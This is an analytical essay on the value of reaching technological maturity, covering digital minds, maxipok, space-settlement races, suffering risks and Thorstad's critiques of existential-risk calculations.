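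One way to keep increasing value is to make pleasure more intense or longer-lasting. Evolution gave us feelings that helped our ancestors reproduce. A few moments in a fire could prevent them from having any more children, while no single meal could increase their number of children nearly as much. This may be why the worst pains seem stronger than the best pleasures. Boredom also stops us from enjoying one thing for long. Designers of digital minds could leave out boredom and make pleasures as strong as our worst pains.

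Another way is to run minds faster. A digital mind might experience thousands of years in one calendar year, but it would need roughly thousands of times as much computing power, so each year of experience would take about the same amount of computation. Speed therefore doesn't increase the total experience that a given amount of resources can support, but it does let one individual keep gaining from wealth long after a human would have stopped.

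If wellbeing means getting what you want, designers could produce it by creating minds that are very easy to satisfy. One of Shulman and Bostrom's examples is a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars. Many people would deny that satisfying such a wish makes a life go well, and some theories of wellbeing exclude unreasonable preferences.

The best size for a mind is also unknown. Suppose a mind that costs c to run has wellbeing proportional to cᵃ. A budget of R can support R/c such minds, with total wellbeing proportional to

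R × cᵃ⁻¹

Suppose a mind's wellbeing is proportional to its size raised to the power a, where size means the resources it uses. Many tiny minds then produce the most wellbeing from a given amount of resources if a is less than 1, and a few giant minds do if a is greater than 1. Shulman and Bostrom think it would be a suspicious coincidence if human-sized minds were best. For minds of any fixed size, doubling the resources doubles total wellbeing, because it doubles the number of minds.

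The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper mixes up two claims. Digital minds might be able to copy themselves quickly and so outnumber us, but this doesn't mean that any one of them benefits more from a resource than a human would. The objection matters more for deciding what each digital mind is owed than for estimating the total value humanity might miss, because many ordinary minds can add up to as much as a few extraordinary ones.

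Shulman and Bostrom consider a compromise that gives efficient digital minds 99.99% of all resources and humans the other 0.01%. A total utilitarian would regard this as about 99.99% as good as giving digital minds everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be more than 90% as good as humans keeping everything, since 0.01% would still make them astronomically rich. The compromise does well on both views because the benefit to humans levels off as their resources grow, while total wellbeing keeps rising.

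### Would digital minds have experiences?

All of this assumes that a mind running on a computer could feel something. Functionalist philosophers believe it could, because they think experience depends on how a system is organised and not on what it is made of. David Chalmers supported this view in 1995 by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one by one with chips that do the same job. The person would behave normally throughout and insist that nothing had changed. It seems implausible that their experience could fade without their noticing.

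In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues took a form of functionalism as a working assumption. They listed features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness and looked for them in AI systems. Their analysis suggested that no system of the time was conscious, but they saw no obvious technical barrier to building one with these features.

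Others think computation is not enough for consciousness. The philosopher John Searle observed that a computer simulation of a rainstorm doesn't make anything wet. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025) that consciousness probably depends on properties of living things, such as the constant work cells do to keep themselves alive. According to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory, consciousness depends on the physical structure of the hardware, so an ordinary computer would have almost no experience even if it simulated a brain perfectly, but a machine with a more brain-like structure might have plenty.

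Philosophers disagree about whether AI systems will ever be conscious. In a 2020 survey by David Bourget and Chalmers, about 39% accepted or leaned towards the view that some future systems will be. AI systems might still matter morally even if they are not conscious. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories of moral status do not require consciousness, and that a machine could have preferences in the sense of goals that explain its behaviour.

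If value requires experience and digital minds have none, Bostrom's 10⁵² digital lives are worth nothing. Using the same stars for biological people in habitats built from rocky planets would allow about 2 × 10⁴⁶ lives. The table shows what is at stake in choosing between them:

| Use of the stars | Lives with experiences, if digital minds are conscious | Lives with experiences, if they are not |
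| --- | --- | --- |
| All for digital minds | 10⁵² | 0 |
| All for biological people | 2 × 10⁴⁶ | 2 × 10⁴⁶ |
| 1% for biological people | about 10⁵² | 2 × 10⁴⁴ |

Someone who simply maximised the expected number of lives would choose digital minds if the chance that they are conscious were above two in a million. Reserving 1% of the stars for biological people seems much wiser, since it gives up only 1% of the total if digital minds are conscious and avoids losing everything if they are not. A civilisation could also study the question for thousands of years before deciding, with almost no reduction in the total.

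Doubts about digital minds therefore weaken the largest estimates, but biological lives alone are enough to sustain the case for maturity.

### Why surviving futures might fall short

A civilisation could reach maturity and still use its resources for something much less valuable than it could have. In the *Better Futures* essays, MacAskill separates the chance of surviving this century from the value of the future if we do survive. He gives an example, close to his own views, in which the chance of survival is 80% and a surviving future is worth 10% as much as the best one we could feasibly achieve. Making survival certain would add

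0.2 × 10% = 2%

of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add

0.8 × 90% = 72%

or 36 times as much. Raising the average surviving future from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk.

The percentages come from comparing a certain future with a gamble. A future is worth 10% if we should be indifferent between getting it for certain and taking a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction. Most people would not take such a gamble if the certain future were wonderful, so the low figure needs an explanation.

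Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that a society could make an enormous moral mistake without noticing. It might treat conscious digital minds as property, ban the most valuable experiences as unnatural, or fill the galaxies with blissful minds when knowledge and friendship also matter. Abundance might not correct such mistakes, because everyone with power could be content with them.

One model treats the value of the future as the product of several factors, each with a random score between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average score on each is 50%, but the average product is only about 3%, and only one future in a thousand scores above 48%. In this model, one low score can make the product low even if the other scores are high. But the low average depends on the scores being random. If a wise society typically scored 90% on all five factors, the product would be 59%.

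Their other argument is about how value grows with resources. On a linear view, where value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect society that filled the Milky Way and went no further would achieve only about one part in 20 billion of what was possible. To get close to what was possible, a civilisation would have to reach nearly all the galaxies and use them in nearly the best way.

Whether a bounded view is much easier to satisfy than an unbounded one depends on how it handles suffering. Suppose we calculate the value of good things and the disvalue of bad things separately, each as R/(R + K), where R is the number of stars supporting them and K is 1, and then subtract the bad from the good. If 10²² stars supported happy lives and one supported misery, the good would count for almost 1 and the bad for 0.5, so that one star would halve the universe's net value.

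Subtracting the bad from the good before applying the limit avoids this, but creates another problem. A million galaxies of misery could cancel a million galaxies of happiness, leaving a future no better than extinction. Adding one happy solar system would then raise its value from zero to half the maximum. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this hard to believe, and conclude that on most plausible views, only a narrow range of possible futures would be great.

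How far ordinary good futures fall short also depends on how much better the best use of resources is than other good uses. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers the possibility that the best use is more than a thousand times as good as the average of other likely uses with positive value. In one survey, over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense, which suggests that extremes can be very far from the norm. But each extra unit of light or sound usually adds less to what we perceive. The paper takes no position, which is reasonable because neither finding is much evidence about minds that nobody has built.

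A narrow target isn't necessarily hard to hit. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aircraft, yet aircraft are common because people design them to fly. A future can also fall short of the best without being bleak. According to a comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, a future worth a hundred-thousandth of the best one could still be free of all the harm and pain in today's world.

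### Does maxipok still hold?

Maxipok tells us to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. Forethought tests it by dividing the effect of an action into two parts. If the action changes the chance of avoiding catastrophe from P₀ to P₁, and the average value of the future without a catastrophe from V₀ to V₁, then, counting a catastrophe as worth nothing,

gain = (P₁ − P₀)V₀ + P₁(V₁ − V₀)

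An action can raise the expected value of the future by making humanity safer or by making a safe future better. Suppose a world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to zero, but its permanent authoritarian control would make the future 5% worse. The net change in expected value, as a fraction of the value of a safe future without that government, is 0.01 − 0.05 = −0.04. Maxipok still favours the world government because it reduces the risk of extinction.

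Maxipok would work well if nearly every future were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, and a low limit on value would help to produce this pattern. If K were one star and suffering were negligible, almost any civilisation that spread to a few hundred stars would get close to the maximum, so there would be little to improve except its chance of spreading that far. Bounded value therefore weakens the case for settling distant galaxies but can strengthen the case for putting survival first.

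Another reason to expect this pattern is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually move towards the best path. Forethought replies that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care. Several groups might also divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly. If half the galaxies were used well and half badly, the future would be worth about half as much as the best one, if value rises in proportion to resources. The division could last, because advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely and defenders might be able to hold star systems against much stronger attackers.

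One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, objected that Bostrom offered maxipok only as a rule of thumb, so exceptions do not show that people would do better with another rule. The commenter also suggested that most permanent choices that lead away from the best futures would lose more than 90% of the value, and would therefore count as existential catastrophes anyway.

This makes part of the dispute a matter of definition. If the typical surviving future is worth only 10% of the best and nothing can improve it, it looks like a flawed realisation, and under maxipok we should avoid it. But a rule that only sorts futures into acceptable and catastrophic ones doesn't account for smaller improvements. Raising a future from 60% to 80% of the best would add a fifth of the best future's value without preventing any catastrophe.

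Another commenter argued that if space were divided among a vast number of groups, good and bad choices would average out. Most surviving futures would then be about equally valuable, and the main task would be to survive until the division. That holds only if we can't change the average, and giving more of the groups good values before they set out would raise it.

A stronger objection seems to be the practical one that rival countries can agree that they don't want the world to end much more easily than they can agree on which values should shape the galaxies. MacAskill thinks the best argument against his position is that improving the long-term future is difficult. He therefore claims only that such work is roughly as important as preventing catastrophe, even though the possible gain in his example is 36 times as large.

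## Could a technologically mature future be bad or wasted?

Mature technology would let a civilisation do nearly anything that physics allows, including things that are worthless or cruel. Its machines might feel nothing, or its settlers might use up the stars in a race to claim them. It could also create more suffering than Earth ever held. If value rises in proportion to resources, failing to reach maturity is no longer a loss once the chance of a terrible future reaches a certain threshold. That threshold is 50% if terrible futures are as bad as good ones are good, and about 9% if they are ten times as bad.

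### Two ways to waste maturity

One of Bostrom's two forms of flawed realisation is "unconsummated realisation", in which a civilisation develops mature technology but never puts it to good use. His example is a future in which machines without consciousness have replaced people, so there is enormous wealth but nobody to enjoy it. In less extreme cases, minds are far less happy than they could be, or are very happy but lead lives that lack something else of great value. These cases overlap with the mediocre but positive futures that MacAskill worries about.

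In "ephemeral realisation", a civilisation uses its technology well at first, but its arrangements are bound to decay. For example, humanity might reach maturity split into factions that then go to war or compete in ways that gradually destroy everything they value. Bostrom suggests that the transition to maturity could be the last chance to form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top.

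He expects later ruin to be unlikely if the initial arrangements are sound. A disaster on one planet could not kill settlers on many others, few dangerous inventions would remain to be discovered, and superintelligent advisers could help people foresee dangers. Critics of space settlement reply that independent settlements would themselves be a source of disaster.

### Why the first years matter so little

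Bostrom argues that a lasting inefficiency does far more damage than a poor start. A newly mature civilisation would have one planet and perhaps some nearby parts of its solar system. Even if it expanded at close to the speed of light, it would need billions of years to reach 1% of the resources it could eventually obtain.

If a civilisation lasts ten billion years with constant resources, doubling its output for the first million years would add 0.01% to its total output. Wasting 1% of its resources throughout would reduce the total by 1%, which is a hundred times as much. If its resources instead grew with the cube of time, as they would for a sphere expanding at a steady speed, the first million years would contribute only about one part in 10¹⁶ of the total.

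Bostrom concludes that a temporary fall in welfare might be worth accepting for a slightly more efficient future. The arithmetic is right, but people could use it to justify almost any sacrifice by the first generations, who would have no reliable way to tell which of their choices would still matter after a billion years. It better supports the modest advice not to lock in a bad arrangement for the promise of quick results.

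### A race for empty stars

Competition could produce that kind of lasting waste. *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson, 1998) models settlers who send "seeds" to "oases", such as stars, where they grow colonies and launch more seeds. Nobody enforces property rights in empty oases, so whoever lands first owns them. The settlers want different things, and each colony chooses its own strategy.

The expected number of new colonies that each colony founds at the frontier is

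G = R/(C × A)

where R is the resources it has built up, C the cost of one seed, and A the number of seeds it must launch for one to survive. If G is above 1, a colony can launch a little earlier, accept fewer successes and still pull ahead. Colonies that do this take over the frontier. The process stops only when G has fallen to 1, so that each colony spends everything it can on speed and founds just one successor on average.

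Toughness is also extremely valuable in this model. If a seed runs a constant risk per light-year, halving that risk reduces A to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds are then equivalent to a million seeds with half the risk per light-year, or a thousand with a quarter of it.

Nothing in this process favours settlers who care about happiness, art or knowledge. Being slightly slower is enough to exclude them. Ignoring cosmic expansion, settlers travelling at 51% of the speed of light would cross a billion light-years 39 million years sooner than those travelling at 50%.

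Hanson expects few colonists to stay far behind the frontier, and those few to be in a hurry to leave, so large regions could remain quiet and full of unused resources. The paper therefore does not predict that settlers will burn everything, despite its title. The unused resources would still be wasted, because the people who could have used them would have moved on or never existed.

### How much would the race burn?

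Armstrong and Sandberg's probe design gives a rough idea of the cost. Launching probes with 500-tonne replicators at 99% of the speed of light, with antimatter rockets for stopping, took 4,390 years of the Sun's output on their assumptions. Applying the same equations to higher speeds, and ignoring dust and cosmic expansion, gives:

| Launch speed | Years of the Sun's output needed | Time saved over a billion light-years, compared with the row above |
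| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% of c | 4,390 | |
| 99.9% of c | 140,000 | 9 million years |
| 99.99% of c | 4 million | 900,000 years |
| 99.999% of c | 130 million | 90,000 years |
| 99.9999% of c | 3.8 billion | 9,000 years |

Rivals who set off together could therefore use up most of a star's remaining output to gain a few thousand years. But a head start works as well as extra speed. A group that launched probes at 99.99% of the speed of light would use less than 0.1% of its star's remaining output, and after a billion light-years the probes would be only 100,000 years behind a beam of light that left with them. A rival who set out more than 100,000 years later could not overtake them within that distance, however much energy it used.

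Selection also requires many generations of colonies with different aims. If one civilisation sends probes directly to every galaxy, as Armstrong and Sandberg propose, it needs only two or three generations to reach every star. Settlers who value happy lives can also spread as fast as anyone else if they wait until they arrive to use the resources. The race is dangerous mainly if several groups leave at about the same time without an agreement. In later work, Hanson (2008) says the outcome depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era.

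### Would settlement lead to war?

In 2018 the philosopher Torres argued in the journal *Futures* and a popular article for *Nautilus* that settling space could make human annihilation more likely. Settlers would evolve and redesign themselves on different worlds until they were separate species with separate ideologies. They would find it hard to understand or trust one another, and some might doubt that the others were conscious. Each side's defences would look to the others like preparations for attack, a problem political scientists call the security dilemma.

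On Earth, governments reduce this danger by enforcing laws. Torres doubts that any government could do so between the stars, since a message would take about 20 years to reach the star Gliese 581. Threats of retaliation might not deter attacks either, because with billions of civilisations nobody could be sure who had attacked. Even a peaceful civilisation might then strike first.

Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, replied that Torres's argument assumes minds unlike ours would have the motives of biological humans. Aggression and favouritism towards kin come from natural selection, and he expects digital societies to leave them behind. He also thinks interstellar war makes little strategic sense. Defenders would have enormous advantages in supply and reconnaissance, they could destroy whatever an invader came to steal, and billions of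 undefended stars would be available elsewhere. Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy galaxies, but Ćirković calculates that pulling the Milky Way's stars apart would take all the energy in more than 3,000 stars like the Sun.

His case against plunder is convincing, but an attacker who acts out of fear doesn't need to capture anything. A 35-tonne probe that hit a planet without braking, at half the speed of light, would release as much energy as 116 billion tonnes of TNT, over 2,000 times the yield of the largest bomb ever tested. Settling space would require huge numbers of such probes.

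Ćirković's claim about motives is also hard to reconcile with his argument that a machine whose goal is to build spaceships would defeat one whose goal is to make paperclips, and would fill the universe with its own values. Even without genes, this would be selection among values, which is what Hanson's model describes.

He is more persuasive about freedom. He argues that minds and cultures will probably diversify on Earth too, so if diversity inevitably leads to war, we would also be justified in suppressing it here, a conclusion he finds repugnant. He also points out that communication delays within the Solar System are trivial, at minutes or hours, so the problems of governing a galaxy are no reason to oppose a settlement on Mars.

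### Waiting, or governing from the start

The political scientist Daniel Deudney objects to settling Mars. *Dark Skies* (2020) argues that the use of space for long-range missiles has already made nuclear war more likely, and that colonies would add serious new threats. According to Crawford's (2022) review, these include wars between colonies and the deliberate steering of asteroids towards Earth. Deudney also fears that a free world government could become a tyranny if it had to defend Earth against other worlds. He proposes that humanity build no colonies or large structures in space for "at least the next several centuries", but continue space science and keep satellites that monitor treaties.

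Crawford agrees that an unregulated expansion would be dangerous. He thinks that if nobody can control rival groups in space, a deliberate asteroid strike is almost certainly more likely in the next few centuries than a natural one large enough to destroy civilisation. But he worries that if humanity waits too long, it could miss a brief chance to leave Earth at all. He would prefer to bring colonies into a federal world government from the beginning. Messages cross the Solar System faster than they crossed the thirteen American states in 1787, so distance alone doesn't rule this out. A review of *Dark Skies* (2023) on the blog Bayesian Investor criticises Deudney for giving little support for his claim that his own policies would turn out better.

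For someone who judges outcomes by adding up lives, the delay sacrifices little value. At a loss of one part in five billion a year, waiting 500 years would forfeit one ten-millionth of what humanity could achieve, so Deudney's policy is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a good future by more than that. The main dispute is whether waiting makes humanity safer, which neither side can measure.

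Recent proposals deal mostly with mining and traffic near Earth. The Belfer Center (2025) finds that they all call for shared "rules of the road" for companies. Common Wealth's *Star Wars* (2025) defends the status of space as a commons under the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Ternier, in *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, compares sharing resources near Earth under rules like those for deep-sea mining, which she tends to favour, with giving states mining rights on the model of the International Telecommunication Union, which coordinates radio frequencies. These proposals would matter to interstellar settlement mainly as precedents. But an agreement among rivals could be much less ambitious than a government of the galaxy if it only has to last until the first probes have an unbeatable lead.

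### Could expansion multiply suffering?

Peaceful settlers could still cause suffering on an enormous scale. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, describes several ways this could happen:

- Settlers could spread wild animals to other planets, where most would die painfully soon after birth, as many do on Earth.
- Scientists or machines could simulate evolution, experiments or wars in enough detail for the simulated creatures to suffer.
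- Useful programs could turn out to feel something like pain, and their owners might run them anyway.

Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space colonisation would cause more suffering than it prevents. This estimate leaves out happiness and other goods, so it is not his probability that the future will be bad overall. His main reason is that life on planets uses only a tiny part of each star's energy. A civilisation that captured the rest could run vastly more minds, and total suffering would rise unless hardly any of them suffered. Settlers might rescue suffering animals on other worlds, but nobody knows whether such animals exist, and environmentalists might want to leave them alone.

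He nevertheless advises people who share his concern not to fight space settlement, because they would probably lose and would make enemies of the people who will decide how it happens. He would rather they accept expansion in exchange for safeguards against suffering. This looks like a good bargain for both sides, since the settlers would give up very little by accepting a rule against cruel simulations.

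Peppiatt (2026), in *The Case Against The Stars*, argues that we should not take an irreversible step if it carries a real risk of catastrophic harm that we can't yet reliably prevent, and we could wait without giving up comparable benefits. He thinks sending out self-replicating probes or founding colonies that can expand on their own meets all these conditions. Settlement within the Solar System, he suggests, may be easier to govern.

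The condition about waiting is the easiest to challenge. A civilisation that waits would lose little to cosmic expansion, but it could lose everything to a catastrophe on Earth, and extinction is irreversible too. The argument is strongest for launching probes to other stars, which a civilisation could postpone while it protected itself in other ways. *Lunacy* (Bramble, 2026), due from Princeton University Press on 20 October, goes further and rejects ten common reasons for the new space age, including the idea of Mars as a backup for Earth.

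### When missing maturity stops being a loss

Bostrom's 2013 paper mentions in a note that some fates may be much worse than death, then sets them aside. Once they are included, the value of maturity can be negative. Suppose a good mature future is worth V, a very bad one is worth −kV, and extinction is worth nothing. If q is the chance that a mature future is very bad,

expected value = (1 − q)V − qkV = V[1 − q(1 + k)]

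This is zero when q = 1/(1 + k). As a share of V, the expected value is:

| Chance of a very bad future | Bad futures as intense as good ones (k = 1) | Bad futures ten times worse (k = 10) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 98% | 89% |
| 5% | 90% | 45% |
| 9.1% | 82% | 0 |
| 20% | 60% | −120% |
| 50% | 0 | −450% |

The thresholds don't depend on the number of stars, because that number multiplies the good and the bad equally. So if the expected value is negative, a larger estimate of the cosmic endowment cannot make it positive.

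Wasted futures lower the thresholds. If half of all mature futures were worth nothing, the thresholds would fall to 25% and 4.5%. If instead the good futures reached only 10% of V, the thresholds would fall to 9% and 1%.

However, a future as bad as −V is hard to reach by accident, because someone would have to devote nearly all of the stars to suffering, and few people want suffering for its own sake. Most of Tomasik's examples are side effects, which would use only part of a civilisation's resources. If 1% of the resources produced suffering ten times as intense as the happiness produced by the rest, the future would still be worth 89% of V. At that intensity, suffering would have to take up about 9% of the resources to cancel out the good.

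The result depends heavily on whether k, the weight of suffering relative to happiness, should be 10. It could be that high because suffering can be more intense than happiness, or because preventing suffering matters more morally. Tomasik's estimate ignores happiness, which is like making k infinite, so any increase in suffering counts against expansion. People who weigh suffering and happiness equally and think deliberate cruelty on a cosmic scale is unlikely will find that the expected value of expansion is well above zero.

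Even then, making the future better can be a higher priority than making it more likely. In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, the Center on Long-Term Risk compares preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures, because it often doesn't make those futures better or worse. If the chance of survival is 80%, the chance that a surviving future is very bad is 5%, and k is 10, then raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.45% of V. Lowering the chance that a surviving future is very bad from 5% to 4% adds 8.8% of V, about twenty times as much.

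### Keeping the option to change course

Bostrom argues for seeking technological maturity despite moral uncertainty because it keeps humanity's options open. The same reason applies to the danger of a very bad future. He warns that we might choose badly even if a genie could grant any wish. He therefore wants a future humanity to have more knowledge, better coordination, more power and uncorrupted values, so that it can then decide what to do. He suggests that it should ideally also be able to end its own existence, in the unlikely case that long and careful deliberation favoured that.

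The ability to stop can make a great difference. Let r be the chance that people on course for a very bad future recognise the danger and stop in time, leaving a value of zero. The threshold becomes

q = 1/[1 + k(1 − r)]

With k at 10, the threshold rises from 9% to 17% if r is 50%, and to 50% if r is 90%.

Tomasik objects that this assumes future people will do the right thing. He expects that if they discovered a huge new source of computing power, most would use it to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. The objection is especially strong because r has to be the chance of stopping in the futures heading for disaster, which are the ones most likely to have a cruel ruler, an indifferent machine or a competition that nobody can leave. More knowledge would help a civilisation that was causing suffering by mistake, but not one whose leaders didn't care. If only half of the very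 bad futures came from honest mistakes, r could be at most 50%.

Distance also limits the chance to reconsider. A radio message can overtake a probe, but it must leave soon enough to arrive first. For a target D light-years away and a probe travelling at speed v, the time left to send a recall after launch is

D × (c/v − 1) years

A message sent at the speed of light could overtake probes heading for the Andromeda galaxy at half that speed if it left within 2.5 million years of their launch. If the probes travelled at 99% of the speed of light, the message would have to leave within about 25,000 years. The probes would also have to obey the message, and settlers racing for empty galaxies would have a strong incentive to build probes that didn't.

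## Does the size of the loss survive doubts about long survival and tiny probabilities?

A civilisation that escapes one catastrophe may fall to the next, so the expected loss from missing maturity depends on how long humanity would otherwise last. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, humanity could expect only four more centuries, not the millions behind the larger estimates. The loss is still enormous if there is a reasonable chance that the danger will pass, or that humanity will capture most of the Sun's energy before it goes extinct. Someone who thinks both are almost impossible can still conclude that the loss is enormous, but only by letting a tiny chance of a vast future outweigh everything else.

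### How a constant risk shrinks the future

Suppose humanity faces the same risk of extinction, r, in every century. Its chance of surviving the next two centuries is (1 − r)², its chance of surviving three is (1 − r)³, and so on. Adding these chances together gives

expected further centuries = (1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r

Humanity could expect to last 4 centuries if the risk per century, r, were 20%, 99 centuries if it were 1% and 999 if it were 0.1%. The Earth-only estimate of 10¹⁶ lives assumes a billion years, or ten million centuries, which humanity could expect to last only if r were about one in ten million.

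People who worry about extinction usually put the present risk far higher. Bostrom describes estimates of 10–20% for this century as fairly typical, though he admits they rely heavily on subjective judgement. If the risk stayed at 20% per century and a billion people lived each century, the expected number of future lives would be four billion instead of 10¹⁶.

Thorstad (2023), in *High risk, low reward*, uses this model, which he credits to Ord, against people who think both that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value. Suppose a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction f and leaves later risks alone. If each century is worth v, getting through this one is worth v/r on average, counting this century and the expected later ones. The policy raises the chance of getting through by f × r, so

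gain = f × r × v/r = f × v

The value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is, because a higher risk leaves more danger to remove but less future to save. Halving a 20% risk is worth as much as halving a 2% risk, and even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one extra century. If the risk started at 20%, even a policy that cut it by 10% in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

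A constant risk works like a discount rate. If the risk is 20% a century, the rate is about 0.22% a year. A critic can therefore give distant lives little weight without claiming that they matter less.

Later centuries might be worth more than this one. Thorstad considers futures in which the Nth century from now is N, N² or N³ times as valuable as the present one. Cubic growth is roughly what a civilisation would achieve by settling space in all directions at a steady speed. The table gives the value of a 10% relative cut in this century's risk, in units of the present century's value:

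| Growth in value | Risk 20% a century | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Linear | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| Quadratic | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | 5 million |
| Cubic | 60.5 | 73,505 | 75 million | 75 billion |

Growth helps most when the risk is low. At 20%, even cubic growth makes the policy worth only about 60 present centuries.

These curves start from today's output and rise smoothly, but technological maturity could bring a sudden jump. A swarm of solar collectors around the Sun would multiply humanity's energy supply by about twenty trillion. Suppose humanity would need ten centuries to build one, value rises in proportion to energy, and the risk stays at 20% a century throughout. Humanity then has an 11% chance of getting that far, and would last another four centuries on average if it did. The future is worth about nine trillion present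 centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth about 200 billion. A short life expectancy therefore removes most of the duration from the estimates but not the gain in output.

### Thorstad's three mistakes

Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023; published in *Ethics* in 2024 under a slightly shorter title) examines particular estimates. The first mistake is to confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over all periods. Bostrom valued a reduction in risk of a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, at 100 million lives. That figure is right only if the reduction gives humanity an extra 10⁻⁸ chance of surviving the full billion years. If humanity started with no chance of surviving that long, the risk in every century would have to fall to about 1.8 in a million (Thorstad gives 1.6), which is around 100,000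 times lower than the usual estimates for this century.

The calculation is right, but its result depends on humanity's existing chance of long-term survival. If humanity already has a 1% chance of lasting a billion years, cutting this century's risk by less than one in a million is enough to add 10⁻⁸ to that chance. Bostrom's claim therefore holds only if humanity already has some chance of long-term safety, which a constant 20% risk rules out.

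The second mistake is to ignore other dangers. Thorstad takes a 2017 estimate in which Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie valued spending $250 billion to cut the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1% of its level. They assumed that humanity would otherwise have ten billion people for a million years. If the biological risk is 2% a century, each year of life saved costs about 12 cents. That cost rises to $50 once the total risk from all causes is 20% a century, and to $250 if the spending reduces the risk only in this century. The best global health programmes save a year of life for roughly $100.

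The third mistake is to assume that people will fill whatever space they have. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most rich countries. Thorstad cites a projection by Mike Geruso and Dean Spears in which fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman and only 20 to 30 billion more people are ever born. Groups with high birth rates might reverse the decline, but their rates are falling too, and children often don't share their parents' preferences about family size.

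This is a good reason to doubt that Earth will hold billions of people for a billion years. It is much weaker evidence about a mature civilisation, which could create digital minds without anyone deciding to raise a child. Thorstad accepts that digital populations designed to expand might come much closer to their maximum size. His correction for a 20% risk leaves 4 × 10¹⁹ expected lives for a civilisation that has already filled the Solar System, about five billion times the number of people alive today. A one-in-a-thousand chance of filling it would still leave 4 × 10¹⁶ expected lives.

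### Could the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan suggested that civilisations enter a dangerous period when technology first gives them the power to destroy themselves, and that those that learn restraint come out of it safe. Thorstad uses the name "time of perils hypothesis" for the claim that risk is high now but will soon fall to a low level. He thinks this hypothesis is the best way to reconcile a high present risk with the view that reducing it is enormously valuable.

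Suppose the risk is r for N centuries, including this one, and much lower after that. If V is the value of the safe period, cutting this century's risk by a fraction f gains

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)ᴺ] + f × r × (1 − r)ᴺ⁻¹ × V

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period and can't exceed v. The second is the extra chance of reaching the safe period, multiplied by its value. With r at 20% and f at 10%, the gain in present centuries is:

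| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10 million | 160,000 | 82,000 | 27,000 | 2,900 | 3.7 |

The first three rows are Thorstad's, and the last applies his formula to the level of risk at which humanity could expect to survive another billion years. A long dangerous period is almost as damaging as a permanent one, because at a risk of 20% per century humanity has only about a 1-in-70,000 chance of surviving fifty centuries.

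Anyone defending the hypothesis must explain why risk would fall so far. Bostrom expects a sound mature civilisation to be safe because it would have many colonies, few dangerous technologies left to discover, and the foresight of superintelligent advisers. Suppose each of ten colonies has an independent 20% chance of being destroyed in a century, and the survivors always resettle the ruins. All ten would then be destroyed in the same century about once in ten million centuries. But if just a hundredth of each colony's risk came from causes that strike all ten at once, the civilisation would last about 500 centuries on average.

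Thorstad thinks the most important dangers are ones that settlements would share. Ord puts the total existential risk for the next century at one in six, and the natural risk at only one in 10,000. A colony on Mars would protect people from an asteroid, but probably not from a superintelligent machine that had already taken over Earth, and travellers might carry an engineered disease there. Settlements light-years away would be safer because they would have years to prepare. But Thorstad expects it to take many millennia to establish them, and if the risk is 20% a century, humanity would probably not survive that long.

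Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that is easy to make, causes enormous harm and has no effective defence. Once almost everything has been invented, the danger from new inventions disappears, but someone may still use the dangerous technologies that already exist. The argument therefore shows that one source of risk will end, but not that total risk will be low.

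Bostrom accepts that foresight is useless without effective action, and he expects a sound mature civilisation to be able to coordinate. This is partly true by definition, because he counts a mature civilisation that poor coordination would eventually ruin as a flawed realisation from the start. The danger of poor coordination therefore lowers the chance of reaching maturity in good order, instead of appearing as a later risk. He warns that even a well-coordinated civilisation could meet hostile outsiders.

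Thorstad also doubts that greater wisdom would be enough. Uniting all nations might make a government care about everyone's safety instead of only its own people's. But several countries already contain at least 5% of humanity, so this would make safety at most twenty times as important to their leaders. Reducing the risk from 20% to one in ten million would require a two-million-fold improvement.

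Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 growth model offers an economic reason for optimism. In it, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety:

risk ∝ Cᵋ × H⁻ᵝ

where C is consumption, H is the output of safety work, and ε and β set how strongly each affects the risk. As people get richer, extra consumption does less for them and they have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, the risk then falls towards zero fast enough for humanity to have a real chance of surviving for billions of years. Thorstad replies that the worst dangers come from technology, not consumption, and that safety technology can be dangerous itself. A system for deflecting asteroids could also aim one at Earth. The model also assumes that society spends the best possible amount on safety, which seems unlikely when each country can leave the cost to others.

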